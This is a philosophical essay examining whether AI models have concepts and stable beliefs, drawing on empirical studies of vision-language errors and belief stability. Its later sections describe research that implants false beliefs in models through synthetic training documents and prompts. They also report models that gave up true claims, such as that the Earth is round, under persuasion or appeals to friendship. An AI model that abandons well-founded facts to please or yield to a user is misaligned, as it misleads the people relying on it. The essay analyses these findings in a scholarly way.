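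Some of the exceptions are also debatable. For example, one exception to the rule that alligators have scales is a soft toy alligator, which a careful person might say isn't an alligator. Frank and Allaway didn't test people, so we can't tell how many of the models' errors involved cases like this.

The experiment bears most directly on Crane's idea that beliefs must stand in the right relations to evidence. A picture of one lioness is very poor evidence about lions in general, but these models treated it as strong evidence. The experiment also bears on Camp's requirement that a thinker can use a concept without being confronted with the thing. The models could answer correctly about lions when the picture matched the correct answer, but often couldn't ignore the picture when it didn't. All eleven models are small by current standards, and larger ones may do much better.

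### Rabbits with four ears

Models can also make the opposite mistake, answering according to what is typical of a kind of thing instead of what the picture shows. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures, for example by adding a leg to birds and mammals or a stripe to the Adidas logo. Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, counted perfectly in the unaltered pictures. Their average accuracy was 17% on the altered pictures and some related puzzles, and 1% on birds with three legs.

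*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid et al., 2026) tested sixteen newer models, including Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, on 554 pairs of pictures. One picture in each pair shows a familiar thing as it normally looks, and the other shows it with a different number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. The models chose from four possible answers.

| | Normal picture | Altered picture |
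|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Average of the sixteen models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B, the best on altered pictures | – | 64.6% |

The human figures are for the majority answer of 25 people who saw each picture for a few seconds, so an individual would probably make more mistakes, but the gap is still very large.

The models chose the normal number in 77% of their errors, compared with about a third if they had picked randomly among the three wrong answers, so poor counting alone doesn't explain the errors. They were also much more likely to give the normal number when a part was missing than when there was an extra one.

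Alzahrani and colleagues then tested what triggers the usual answer. Calling a parrot "the animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the animal's name wasn't responsible. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy on the altered pictures by 4.3 points, which suggests that recognising the animal partly caused the errors. The models' internal states contained at least some of the information needed to answer correctly, but their attention to the relevant parts of the picture was weaker when they gave the usual number. Artificially increasing that attention reduced the errors.

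The researchers normally switched reasoning off. Switching it on for four open models raised accuracy on the altered pictures by only 3.8 points on average. They didn't try this with Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.6 Luna, and companies have since released stronger models, so the best current systems may score higher with reasoning on.

### How an answer can be conceptual and still get the picture wrong

Suppose a model sees the rabbit with four ears and says that it has two. The model may have recognised the animal as a rabbit, used the general belief that rabbits have two ears, and concluded that this one does too. That is just the kind of inference that Crane and Brandom associate with concepts. A parrot trained to say a number whenever it saw ears would have no reason to say "two". So the wrong answer can be evidence that the model has the concept of a rabbit, and also evidence that it looked at the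 picture badly. (A sceptic could say that the model only associates rabbits with the number two, and this experiment doesn't rule that out.)

It may even be reasonable to rely on general knowledge in this way. Imagine someone with poor eyesight, who mistakes two ears for four once in every thousand rabbits, and suppose that one rabbit in 10,000 really has four. If she seems to see four ears, the probability that they are really there is

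0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.09.

She should therefore say that the rabbit has two ears. Now suppose she learns that someone has altered one picture in ten to show a rabbit with four ears. The same calculation gives

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001) ≈ 0.99,

and she should trust her eyes.

Alzahrani and colleagues gave the models such a warning, telling them that some images were digitally altered and that they should count only what they saw. Average accuracy on the altered images rose only from 49.5% to 53.8%. This is stronger evidence against the models than their original errors, because a good reasoner would have changed her answers much more after the warning. A model's answer could still be justified if its vision were poor enough, but then we would expect it to make more mistakes on ordinary images and to spread its errors more evenly.

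The result is also a problem for using belief-independence to test whether an output is nonconceptual. The model usually answers "two" because it recognises a rabbit and draws on what it knows about rabbits, so the answer seems to be conceptual. But the answer largely persists after the warning, as a visual illusion does when the viewer knows about it. If we treated everything that persists in this way as nonconceptual, we would have to treat "two" as nonconceptual as well.

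### Illusions and textbook answers

Optical illusions cause a similar problem, because models have read about them. Vo and colleagues tested five models on six illusions, including the Müller-Lyer lines, using both the original and a version altered to reverse the correct answer. For example, two shapes that only look different in size in the original really are different in the altered version. A model that always gave the textbook answer would be right about every original and wrong about every altered version, so it would score 50%. The five models scored about as well as chance and leaned heavily towards the textbook answers.

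Other evidence suggests that models might struggle with these figures even if they had never read about illusions. According to the University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026), researchers there gave versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the kinds of test used in eye clinics. The models were excellent at recognising objects but bad at comparing the lengths of lines, which is the skill the Müller-Lyer illusion requires. If a model can't tell which of two plain lines is longer, its answer about the illusion can't show whether a perception has persisted despite a contrary belief.

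Watanabe's versions without the misleading features partly address this problem, since they can show whether a model judges the plain lines accurately. But to show that a model has an illusion in the human sense, researchers would also have to show that adding the fins shifts its judgement by an amount that depends on the fins' angle. A model only repeating a textbook would probably give the same answer at every angle.

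The Auckland result also matters for the argument from fineness of grain, which relies on people seeing finer differences than they have concepts for. By contrast, a model that names objects well but compares lines badly seems to have better concepts than perception of simple differences, at least in what it can report. Its vision encoder may still register these differences without passing them on in a form the language model can use.

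### Connecting an answer with background facts

A model that believes a heron can wade in a pond should also know that herons have long legs and that ponds are usually shallow. SRI's 2022 test of conceptual consistency tests for this kind of consistency. For each main question, the researchers used a database of common knowledge to find chains of facts connecting the question's concepts, then turned those facts into further questions. The model's background score was the share of these further questions it answered correctly. The researchers then measured how well the background scores predicted which main questions the model would get right.

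They measured this with a statistic called average precision. Suppose there are four main questions, ranked from the highest background score to the lowest, and the model gets the first, second and fourth right. At each correct answer, we take the proportion of questions up to that point that the model got right, and then average these proportions:

(1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4) / 3 ≈ 0.92.

If the model instead got the second, third and fourth main questions right, the result would be (1/2 + 2/3 + 3/4) / 3, or about 0.64. It would have answered just as many main questions correctly, but its background knowledge would predict less accurately which ones it got right.

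In the 2022 results, larger models were generally more consistent, but popular models could still score poorly. Those models are now obsolete, and the measure, average precision, works less well for better models because a model that gets every main question right scores 1 even if it gets most of the background questions wrong.

Conceptual consistency is closer to Crane's test than similarity is, because it measures whether knowledge of one fact goes together with knowledge of others. But a model might do well on both kinds of question about herons just because people write a lot about herons. To find out whether it connects the facts, a researcher could tell it that a certain pond is three metres deep with steep sides, and check whether its answer is still that a heron could wade there.

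### Putting familiar concepts together in new ways

A four-eared rabbit is a new combination of familiar things, so the altered pictures also bear on Evans's generality constraint. The sixteen models answered correctly for about half of these pictures. But the constraint concerns what a thinker can think, and a model that answers "two" may still be able to represent a rabbit with four ears. Answers improved when researchers increased a model's attention to the relevant parts, which suggests that models sometimes have this ability but fail to use it.

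The reverse dictionary task provides some evidence of composition in language models. The model has to combine the words of a description to find what they describe. Xu and colleagues found that its predictions were sensitive to word order, so it was using at least some of the description's structure as well as its words. But all the right answers were existing words for existing concepts. Xu and colleagues also list composition among the things that models still do inconsistently, and say that their method needs to be extended to cover it.

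A stricter test would use descriptions of things that have no name, such as an umbrella that opens only in dry weather. The model would have to state what follows from the description, for example that the umbrella would be useless in the rain but might still give some shade. It would then have to pick the right object from pictures in which the other umbrellas share some of its features. People would need to take the same test, since some combinations of concepts are hard for anyone to understand.

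## Whether the tests need a stable store of background beliefs

Several tests for conceptual outputs depend on what else a model believes. Crane's test looks for inferences that connect an output to other beliefs, and the test of belief-independence applies only when the model believes something that contradicts its output. This suggests an argument against using such tests on language models:

1. To find out whether an output responds to a model's other beliefs, we have to know what those beliefs are during the test.
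2. We can know this only if the model has a stable store of beliefs that stays the same from one prompt to the next.
3. Models have no such store, because what they believe shifts with the prompt.
4. So these tests give no verdict on a model's outputs.

Suppose a model keeps calling a stick in water "bent" after a researcher has explained refraction. Its answer might come from a visual state that beliefs don't affect. But the model might also have rejected the explanation, or accepted it when asked about light and then dropped it when the topic changed to the stick. We can't tell what the answer shows unless we know which of these happened.

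### Why a belief might need other beliefs

The idea that we can't test a belief by itself goes back to W. V. O. Quine, who argued in 1951 that we test a claim together with the rest of what we believe. If a hiker expects to reach a lake and finds a field, she can conclude that her map is wrong, that she misread her compass, or that the lake has dried up. Quine compared our beliefs to a web. We can easily revise the beliefs at its edge, but revising those near the centre would force changes almost everywhere else. *Epistemology of Language Models* (Kim and Thorne, 2024) contrasts Quine's view with traditional epistemology, which considers separately whether each claim is justified.

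Donald Davidson made the related claim that having any belief requires having many others. He doubted that a dog that chases a cat and then barks up at an oak believes that the cat is in the tree, though we would ordinarily say it does. He thought the dog would also need other beliefs about trees, for example that they grow, need water and can burn. There is no fixed list of these, but without a good number of them nothing would make the dog's belief a belief about a tree.

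Brandom's version concerns inference. What someone should conclude from a claim depends on her collateral commitments, the other claims she is already committed to. If Ben thinks herons eat frogs and learns that there is a heron in the pond, he should worry about the frogs, but someone who thinks herons eat only fish has no reason to. Eppler and Heil, in *Towards a Pragmatical Grounding of Large Language Models*, quote Brandom's remark that updating is "highly sensitive to collateral commitments or beliefs". Queloz, in *Beyond Interpretability and Explainability*, quotes Brandom's slogan that "one must have many concepts in order to have any", which implies that a parrot that can only squawk "heron" doesn't have the concept of a heron.

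Philosophers call such views holism. Holism supports the idea that a believer needs many beliefs at once, but it doesn't imply that these beliefs have to last. Someone whose beliefs changed every morning could still have many connected beliefs each day. Holism alone therefore doesn't establish the argument's second premise, which has to rest on how we find out what someone believes.

### Telling weak revision from rejected evidence

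An invented example illustrates the difficulty. A researcher shows a model the stick in 1,000 separate runs, and the model outputs "bent" in 80% of them. The researcher then repeats the experiment with an explanation of refraction added, and the model outputs "bent" in 30%.

The explanation might have a limited effect in every run, reducing the chance of "bent" from 80% to 30%. Or the model might accept the explanation in only 60% of the runs. In those it would revise its answer completely, from 80% to 0%, while in the other 40% it would hardly revise it, from 80% to 75%. The overall rate would be the same:

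0.6 × 0% + 0.4 × 75% = 30%.

To distinguish these possibilities, the researcher can also check in each run whether the model accepts refraction, for example by asking whether a coin at the bottom of the pond is deeper than it looks. The table shows what she would find if the model accepted refraction in 600 of the 1,000 runs.

| How the model revises | "Bent" when it accepts refraction (600 runs) | "Bent" when it doesn't (400 runs) | Total |
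|---|---|---|---|
| Partly, in every run | 180 (30%) | 120 (30%) | 300 |
| Fully, but only if it accepts refraction | 0 (0%) | 300 (75%) | 300 |

A researcher can distinguish the two patterns from the separate columns, but not from the total. If the model says "bent" in 180 of the runs in which it accepts refraction, something that this belief doesn't control is affecting its answer. If it never says "bent" in those runs, its answer responds to its beliefs as Crane's test requires, and the variation is in whether it accepts the explanation. The researcher can therefore reach a verdict even when the model's beliefs shift, so long as they are measured in every run.

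If she asks about the coin first, the question may remind the model of refraction and change its answer about the stick. If she asks about it second, the model may fit its reply to what it has just said. She could avoid both problems by letting the model reason about the explanation, copying the conversation at that point, and asking one question in each copy. Smolin and Wilder did something similar when they collected several reports after one piece of reasoning. In some runs, she should also try a bad explanation, such as that water softens wood, in case the model agrees with whatever it reads.

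This method would fail if a model accepted refraction for the coin, rejected it for a fish a moment later, and showed no pattern in when it accepted or rejected it. The model would then have no settled background belief to compare with its answer. The argument holds only if models behave this way, which depends on where they might hold background beliefs and how stable those beliefs are.

### Background beliefs in the weights

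The weights are the obvious candidate for a stable store because they stay the same between conversations. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2025), in *Rectifying Belief Space via Unlearning to Harness LLMs' Reasoning*, define a model's belief space as the set of all propositions it considers true. Some come directly from the training data, and the model constructs others itself. In their example, a model combines the fact that fish have gills with the idea that swallows fly as if swimming, concludes that swallows are fish, and answers that swallows have gills.

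Niwa and colleagues looked for the belief behind a model's answer by giving the model the question and the answer and having it fill in the fact that connected them. They then adjusted the weights so that the model was less likely to produce the false connecting facts and more likely to produce the true ones. In three models with about 7 billion weights each, this raised accuracy on new questions by up to 9.6 percentage points. Training the models directly against their wrong answers instead lowered accuracy on new questions in one dataset by 2.4 to 3.3 points. The difference suggests that many answers depend on the same facts, as we would expect if the weights held a web of beliefs.

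But the definition of a belief space assumes that a model either considers a proposition true or doesn't, regardless of how someone asks about it. If the argument is correct, that assumption is false. The model may also have generated the connecting facts to fit its answers. The gains show that changing these facts helps, but not that the model relied on them before the change.

A more direct approach is to change one fact in the weights and see what else changes. If a footballer moves to another team, for example, facts that depend on his team should change but his nationality should not. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this for five methods of editing GPT-J, an old model with 6 billion weights. On average, the edits correctly updated 62.5% of the facts that should have changed,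 but they also corrupted 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same. Even the best method correctly updated only 68.2% of the facts that should have changed, and it corrupted 54.5% of the others.

The figure for facts that should change may be too high. *PropMEND* (2025) reports that for 31.9% of the questions about consequences in the same benchmark's test set, the answer appears word for word in the edit, so a model can answer those questions correctly by copying.

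These results are weaker evidence against the idea that the weights hold a connected set of beliefs than they seem, because the editing methods write a new answer into the network without giving the model any reason for it. If surgeons could alter a single memory in someone's brain, her beliefs might also stop fitting together, but that wouldn't show they had been unconnected before the operation.

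Training on synthetic documents, another way of changing the weights, has worked much better. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used one model to write news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated a false claim as true. They then trained another model, Llama 3.3 70B, on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. One of their 24 claims was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. A model trained on this claim used the higher temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven. It also accounted for the extra heat when it described safety rules for a commercial bakery or estimated a bakery's equipment maintenance costs. AlphaEdit, a leading method of surgical editing, rarely made false claims spread this way.

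Before generating the documents, the researchers had to write several paragraphs about a world in which each claim was true. A different law of gravity, for example, raises the question of whether a year on Earth would still be as long. Quine would have expected such questions, since it is hard to change one belief without changing others. But because the documents drew on these descriptions, the model may have read about some of the consequences instead of working them out.

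Most of the implanted beliefs also survived attempts to dislodge them, unless they contradicted basic knowledge. Slocum and colleagues told the model that its training had included something false and that it should rely on common sense. They also had another model argue against the claim over four turns. Truth probes usually classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false. Probes trained specifically to find implanted falsehoods detected most of them but missed the most plausible ones, which were about recent events.

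The clearest failure involved a claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, so that doubling the distance between two objects would cut the force to an eighth instead of a quarter. The model used this law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when it had to criticise a passage that stated it. This is the kind of shift the argument is about, and anyone who treated the law as a fixed background belief would get misleading results. But the law conflicts with almost everything a model learns about physics. For more plausible claims, the weights seem stable enough to provide background beliefs for a test.

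### Background beliefs in the context

Weights can't supply beliefs about a particular stick or pond, so a test also needs beliefs that the model forms from its context. A model's activations respond to what it learns during a conversation, so its connected answers can change while its weights stay the same. Eppler and Heil doubt that a model can form such beliefs. They infer that it can't adjust its connected beliefs when it learns something new because a conversation doesn't change its weights, but this inference doesn't account for the changes in its activations.

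It is less clear whether a model believes what it reads in its prompt. Slocum and colleagues put their false claims in the prompt, worded to be as convincing as possible. The model used the claims in related tasks but often gave them up when challenged.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to make beliefs of this kind more robust. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false claims, stating each document's claim in a marked part of the prompt. They then put new claims in the same place and counted an answer as showing belief only if the model acted on the claim and never mentioned the prompt as its source. By this measure, the model believed the new claims 9% of the time before training, 65% after training on 100 claims, and 86% after training on 10,000.

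This measure is strict. When the original model went along with a claim, it almost always said where the claim had come from, but a visitor who says that the pond is three metres deep according to the warden may well believe it. Still, the researchers found an internal difference between the original and trained models. They used the Jacobian lens to count words such as "false" and "wrong" that each model's activations inclined it to say. In the original model, the count was much higher when the prompt contained a false claim than when it contained no claim. In the trained model, the count was no higher for a false claim than for a true one.

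Even after training, beliefs from the prompt held up less well than implanted ones when a user asked whether the model was sure and said that authoritative sources disagreed. However, implanting a claim in the weights made models worse at distinguishing real things from fictional ones such as Hogwarts, whereas models that took their claims from the prompt mostly kept this ability. If a test needs a belief for only one conversation, it may be better to put the belief in the prompt.

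The context can also change a model's existing beliefs. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models about moral dilemmas and safety before and after ten rounds of conversation with another model. In the debate condition, both models argued their side, while in the persuasion condition, one tried to convince the other. They also gave each model a task in which its choice of action implied a view. The table shows how often the models changed sides.

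| Model | Stated view, after debate | Stated view, after persuasion | Choice of action, after persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 43.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 37.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 19.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 25.0% |

Models also changed their views when nobody was trying to persuade them. After reading long political texts, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers to political questions. GPT-5 changed 13.5% after reading, but only 1.7% after doing its own research on the web. GPT-5's answers therefore don't seem to change much merely because someone asks twice, so most of the 72.7% probably reflects the persuasion.

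These shifts are large, but they concern questions on which people also change their minds when they hear arguments. They don't show that a model's grasp of refraction would shift in the same way, and nobody argues against refraction in the stick test. The test also takes only a few turns, and drift may level off even in long conversations. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that the gap between a model's word probabilities and those of a reference model didn't keep growing, although this gap doesn't measure belief.

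### Background beliefs in an external memory

A designer who wants a stable store could build one. *Enriching a Model's Notion of Belief using a Persistent Memory* (2021) proposes ascribing beliefs to a system that contains both a language model and a lasting memory, which is meant to make the system's answers more consistent. For example, a system that believes eagles are birds should say so however someone words the question, and should also say that eagles have feathers and lay eggs.

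A memory of this kind is convenient for a tester because she can read it, but the model also has to use it. A note that the pond is three metres deep is no more a belief than a forgotten diary entry if the model still answers that herons can wade across it. The model may also follow the note for one question and its weights for another. *BeliefShift* (2026) compares models with and without access to retrieved documents for a related reason, since retrieval helps models recall facts but its effect on how they track beliefs is less well understood. A researcher would still have to check in each run whether the memory had affected the answer, so an external store saves less work than it seems to.

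### Whether models have core beliefs

If any of a model's beliefs are fixed, they should include the ones that much else depends on. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) calls these core beliefs and distinguishes them from beliefs merely held with confidence. We may be certain of a friend's middle name, but little else would change if we were wrong, whereas giving up 2 + 2 = 4 would affect all counting and measurement.

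The researchers tried to talk models out of five such claims by arguing that the Earth is flat, the Moon landing was fake, evolution is false, Barcelona is the capital of Spain, and 2 + 2 = 5. They regarded the Spanish capital as the least central of the five. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors in February 2026, with five fresh conversations for each model and claim. They counted a model as giving way if it accepted the falsehood or openly suspended judgment.

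They offered no evidence against the claims themselves. Instead, they used four kinds of pressure:

- They appealed to friendship or trust.
- They argued that a model only repeats its training data and so knows nothing.
- They used the model's earlier concessions against it.
- They criticised the way it was arguing.

All sixteen models gave way in at least some conversations. The older ones typically did so within three to eight turns, often after appeals to friendship alone. When a user asked DeepSeek Reasoner to take a risk and stop hiding behind its training data, it replied that the Earth was flat. Newer models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 resisted such appeals much better, but they gave way to a longer argument in which they first admitted that they couldn't check their own reasoning and then accepted that they therefore couldn't reject any particular claim.

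A person who can't answer a sceptic will usually go on believing that two and two make four. Sokol and colleagues observe that no model kept its belief in this way at the point where it gave way. This is less informative than it sounds, because a model that had kept its belief wouldn't have counted as giving way.

The study shows that these models can give up central claims under pressure, but not how often they do. The researchers recorded a model as having given way if it did so in even one of five conversations, and they counted suspending judgment together with accepting the falsehood. It is also unclear whether every conversation lasted 20 turns or ended once the model gave way, since the paper describes both. Without a human comparison, we can't tell how unusual the models are. Sokol and colleagues accept most of these limits and conclude only that the models didn't always protect the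 five claims.

This is weaker than what the argument needs. A researcher who explains refraction to a model doesn't spend the next ten turns trying to get the model to deny it. Sokol and colleagues cite earlier work by Moore and colleagues, who found that models answer simple factual questions fairly consistently when someone rewords or translates them, and controversial questions less consistently. A model's belief in refraction may therefore be stable enough for the stick test even if a determined user could argue the model out of it.

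It is also unclear whether a model that gives way has changed its belief. After GPT-4o agreed that the Earth was flat, it explained that ships recede rather than dip below the horizon, and that the sun circles overhead like a lamp. On Crane's test, these inferences indicate belief. But a novelist could write the same things about an imaginary world, and Sokol and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have been doing something similar. One could check by copying the conversation and asking the model to plan a flight from Chile to Australia. If it gives the usual route and flight time, it is still relying on a round Earth.

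### How long a background belief has to last

The invented example suggests that the second premise is too strong. A background belief only has to last until the researcher has measured both the belief and the output it is supposed to influence, which may take only a few turns. If we follow Chalmers and treat each conversation as a separate believer, a difference between two conversations is like a difference between two people. We can test whether visitors to a pond revise their beliefs about the stick when they accept refraction, even if some visitors have never heard of refraction.

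If we accept this reply, a positive result is evidence only about the conversation we tested. To say that the model itself has the concept *bent*, we would need similar results from many conversations. The reply also doesn't help if the model contradicts itself within a conversation.

Human beliefs also vary with context. David Lewis once thought that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He didn't notice the contradiction because he relied on different parts of this picture at different times. Philosophers call this fragmentation. We can still test whether someone with fragmented beliefs has the concept of a street, but we have to find out which beliefs they are relying on at the time.

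The comparison has a limit. Queloz (2025), in *Explainability Through Systematicity*, cites Bernard Williams's point that if a person's beliefs change too often for no external reason, we stop regarding them as beliefs. Williams suggested we might call them "propositional moods". Lewis's beliefs about the street and the railway presumably lasted long enough for a patient questioner to discover them. A model whose answers changed whenever someone rephrased a question would be much harder to understand.

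### Whether concepts need a web at all

Jerry Fodor rejected holism in favor of atomism, the view that a concept gets its content from its relation to things in the world and not from its connections to other concepts. He thought a mind could in principle grasp the thought that Mary loves John but be unable to grasp the thought that John loves Mary, although he believed no such minds exist. Holists think the idea of such a mind makes no sense, because they hold that grasping a thought partly consists in knowing how it relates to other thoughts.

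If Fodor is right, we can test for a concept without knowing what else a model believes. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) describes four tests that fit this approach fairly well. Three of them change the network's internal state while keeping the input image the same, so they can show what the state does without asking the model for its opinions. Evans's generality constraint doesn't require fixed beliefs either, since someone can entertain the thought that the road is bent without believing it.

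Atomism is less useful for testing whether an output expresses a belief that responds to evidence. Even if the word "bent" gets its meaning directly from bent things, we still have to know whether the model accepts refraction before we can say it has ignored the evidence.

Holists could also avoid the problem by distinguishing between two kinds of connection. Someone who has the concept of a heron should always be ready to infer that a heron is a bird, but she can change her mind about whether there is one in the pond. If only connections of the first kind fix a concept, a model could keep its concepts while many of its opinions shifted. Quine, however, denied that there is a sharp line between claims true because of what our words mean and claims true because of how the world is.

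Without such a distinction, holism has trouble with people as well as models. If all of someone's beliefs helped determine her concept of a heron, she would get a slightly different concept whenever she learned something new about herons, and it would be hard to explain how she could change her mind about the same birds. This well-known objection to strong forms of holism suggests that no plausible version should require a thinker's whole web of beliefs to stay fixed.

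### How far a model's claims should form a system

Queloz sets a more flexible requirement than having a fixed store of beliefs. He describes an ideal body of thought as consistent, coherent, comprehensive, based on principles, and economical in how many it uses. People don't fully meet this ideal, but he argues that anyone who counts as thinking about the world must at least strive for it. A person who didn't care at all whether her judgments contradicted one another wouldn't be treating them as judgments about the same things.

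Queloz uses "striving" to mean that a model tends to produce claims that fit together, and to notice and correct contradictions, either by itself or when someone points them out. The model doesn't have to want anything. He thinks current training encourages this indirectly, because people prefer answers that make sense as a whole. But models still make claims in one conversation that contradict their claims in another, and he compares them to newspapers published without regard for whether today's edition agrees with yesterday's.

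A researcher could test whether a model strives for a system by showing it opposite answers it gave about refraction in two runs and asking which is right. A model that does should recognise the conflict and settle it by appealing to other things it accepts, such as how lenses work. It should also choose the same answer when the order is reversed. If it accepted both answers, or always chose the last one, we would have much less reason to treat its claims as beliefs.

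The core-beliefs study complicates this proposal, because Sokol and colleagues defeated the models largely by leading them into contradictions, which the models often resolved by giving up something true. The models seem to have the aversion to contradiction that Queloz requires, but they seem bad at choosing which claim to drop. Consistency alone can't guide that choice, since "2 + 2 = 5" is consistent with a strange enough set of other beliefs. Queloz's other criteria could help. Without ordinary arithmetic, a model couldn't explain why counting works, but it could drop a concession it made two turns earlier and lose almost nothing.

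Queloz thinks that how systematic a model should be depends on what it does, what people need from it, and who those people are. A network that only marks possible tumours on a scan can be useful without connecting its outputs to anything else. But if a model also explains a diagnosis to a patient, what it says about the scan, the disease and the treatment has to fit together for as long as she relies on it.

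## What justification would require of a model

A model's claims can fit together and still be groundless. Suppose a woman's hands have begun to shake and her liver tests are abnormal. She describes this to a multimodal model and sends it a close-up photograph of her eye. It answers, "There's a brown ring around the edge of your cornea, so you probably have Wilson's disease." In this rare inherited disorder, copper builds up in the liver and brain, and often leaves a brown or greenish ring in the cornea. The first part of the answer describes the picture, and the second is a conclusion drawn from it. A sceptic who thinks that models have no beliefs will say that neither part can be justified. But even people who think that models have beliefs can disagree about whether the answer is justified, because they disagree about what justification is.

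### How a picture can support a belief

The conclusion about Wilson's disease rests on the report of a brown ring, and the report rests on whatever the photograph produced inside the model. In 1956 Sellars raised a problem about how this last kind of support could work in people. Philosophers now usually present it as a dilemma:

1. If a sensory state has no conceptual content, it makes no claim about the world. Nothing follows from it, so it can't support a belief.
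2. If a sensory state has conceptual content, it does make a claim, which might be false. It then needs support itself, as a belief does.
3. So sensory states can't be where justification begins.

The vision encoder's output seems to fall under the first premise. On Sellars's view, its grid of vectors is no more a reason to believe anything than the cornea itself is. If some later state in the model amounts to the claim that there is a brown ring, we can ask what justifies that claim, and we seem to face the original question again.

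McDowell accepts the first premise and rejects the second. He thinks experience has conceptual content but isn't a belief. Someone who understands refraction sees the stick in the pond as bent without believing that it is. Her experience doesn't commit her to a view of its shape, so she has nothing yet to justify. When she has no reason to doubt what she sees, she can believe it, and her experience is then her reason for the belief. Critics object that if an experience presents the stick as bent, it is fair to ask why anyone should trust it. McDowell answers that when perception works as it should, we see the facts themselves, and nothing could be a better reason for a belief than the fact that makes it true.

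For the model's report to be justified in McDowell's way, the model would need a state that already applies the concepts *brown* and *ring*, and be able to accept or reject what that state represents. A researcher could test for this by telling the model that the photographer used a tinted lens. If the model still represented the ring as brown but no longer concluded that the ring was brown, it would have something like McDowell's distinction between experience and judgement. If the picture led to the word "brown" regardless of what else the model had read, McDowell would presumably say that the picture caused the report but was not a reason for it.

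Nonconceptualists reject the first premise instead. Alston (2002), in *Sellars and the "Myth of the Given"*, agrees with Sellars that nobody can know that something is the case without using concepts. But he argues that we also have a direct, nonconceptual awareness of objects. A fruit can look to someone the way mangoes typically look even if she has never formed the concept of a mango. Similarly, if we think about our front yard with our eyes shut, we can only wonder whether there are squirrels on the grass, but when we open our eyes the squirrels are present to us. Alston thinks this awareness supports our beliefs, because it is reasonable to treat the way things look as a reliable but fallible guide to how they are. His argument does little to show that a model's beliefs could be justified, since the awareness he describes is conscious and it is far from clear that any model is conscious.

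Other nonconceptualists ask less of the perceiver. Apolinário (2024), in *Não-conceitualismo e Percepção*, traces the trouble to the assumption that one state can support another only as a premise. In his view, a perceiver who forms a belief puts into concepts what her perception already represents without them, and this step isn't an inference. He follows Tyler Burge, Mikkel Gerken and Peter Graham in distinguishing justification, which depends on reasons available to the believer, from entitlement, which doesn't. (This is not entitlement in Brandom's sense, which a speaker can lose when others challenge her.) A toddler who sees a dog is entitled to believe that there is a dog in front of her, although she couldn't defend this belief and doesn't know how her eyes work.

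Perceptual entitlement seems to be the model's best chance. On Burge's theory, it depends on how reliable a perceptual system is in its normal environment, the one in which its states came to represent what they do. For a vision encoder, the nearest equivalent of that environment is probably the range of pictures it was trained on. A model trained on many photographs of eyes might be entitled to report the ring, but one trained on hardly any wouldn't be entitled to do so just because it was good at recognising herons.

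The entitlement would also cover only what the model got from the picture. The models that described a four-eared rabbit as having two ears were apparently relying on information they already had about rabbits, so they had no perceptual entitlement to that number. Perception alone also couldn't entitle a model to the conclusion that the woman has Wilson's disease. The model would also need the information that copper causes such rings, so we need theories that apply to conclusions as well as perceptions.

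### Reliability and the choice of process

According to reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979, a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs, even if the believer doesn't know that it does. Reliabilism therefore looks easy to apply to a model, because we can count the model's right answers.

The difficulty is deciding which answers to count. Suppose researchers have tested the model on 10,000 questions, and that a process must be right at least 80% of the time to justify a belief. The model's answer to the woman belongs to every category in this table of invented results, and each category falls within the one above it.

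| Process | Questions | Correct | Reliability | Is the answer justified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 10,000 | 9,500 | 95% | Yes |
| Answering questions about rare diseases | 200 | 110 | 55% | No |
| Answering questions about rare diseases from a photograph of a typical sign | 40 | 36 | 90% | Yes |
| Doing so when the photograph is slightly blurred | 10 | 6 | 60% | No |

The verdict changes at every row, although the model and its answer remain the same. We could keep narrowing the description until it fitted only this one answer. The process would then be 100% reliable if the answer was true and 0% reliable if it was false, so every true belief would be justified. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman call this the generality problem.

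Reliabilists often reply that the right category is the psychological process that produced the belief. With a model, researchers could look for that process in its activations. If the same internal steps lead from a visible sign to the name of a disease, whatever the disease, then the third row gives the relevant figure. This reply is promising, but every question passes through the same layers of the network, and no two questions produce exactly the same activations. Researchers would still have to decide how similar two runs must be to count as the same process.

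Laurence BonJour doubted that reliability would be enough for justification, even if we could measure it. In 1980 he described Norman, who is a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects but has no evidence that clairvoyance is possible or that he has it. One day Norman comes to believe that the President is in New York City, and he is right. A simple form of reliabilism implies that his belief is justified. BonJour thinks the belief is irrational, because from Norman's point of view it is no better than a hunch.

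We can deny that Norman's belief is justified without denying that a similar model's is. Take a model that names the right disease from photographs of eyes 95% of the time, but can't point to any sign in the picture and knows nothing about its own record. It seems to be no better justified than Norman. But a toddler also lacks evidence that her senses are reliable, and few people would call her irrational for believing what she sees. Graham can explain how she differs from Norman, because sight has the function of representing the world accurately, whereas Norman's clairvoyance just happens to be accurate. The model is more like the toddler in this respect, because training kept the weights that produced correct diagnoses.

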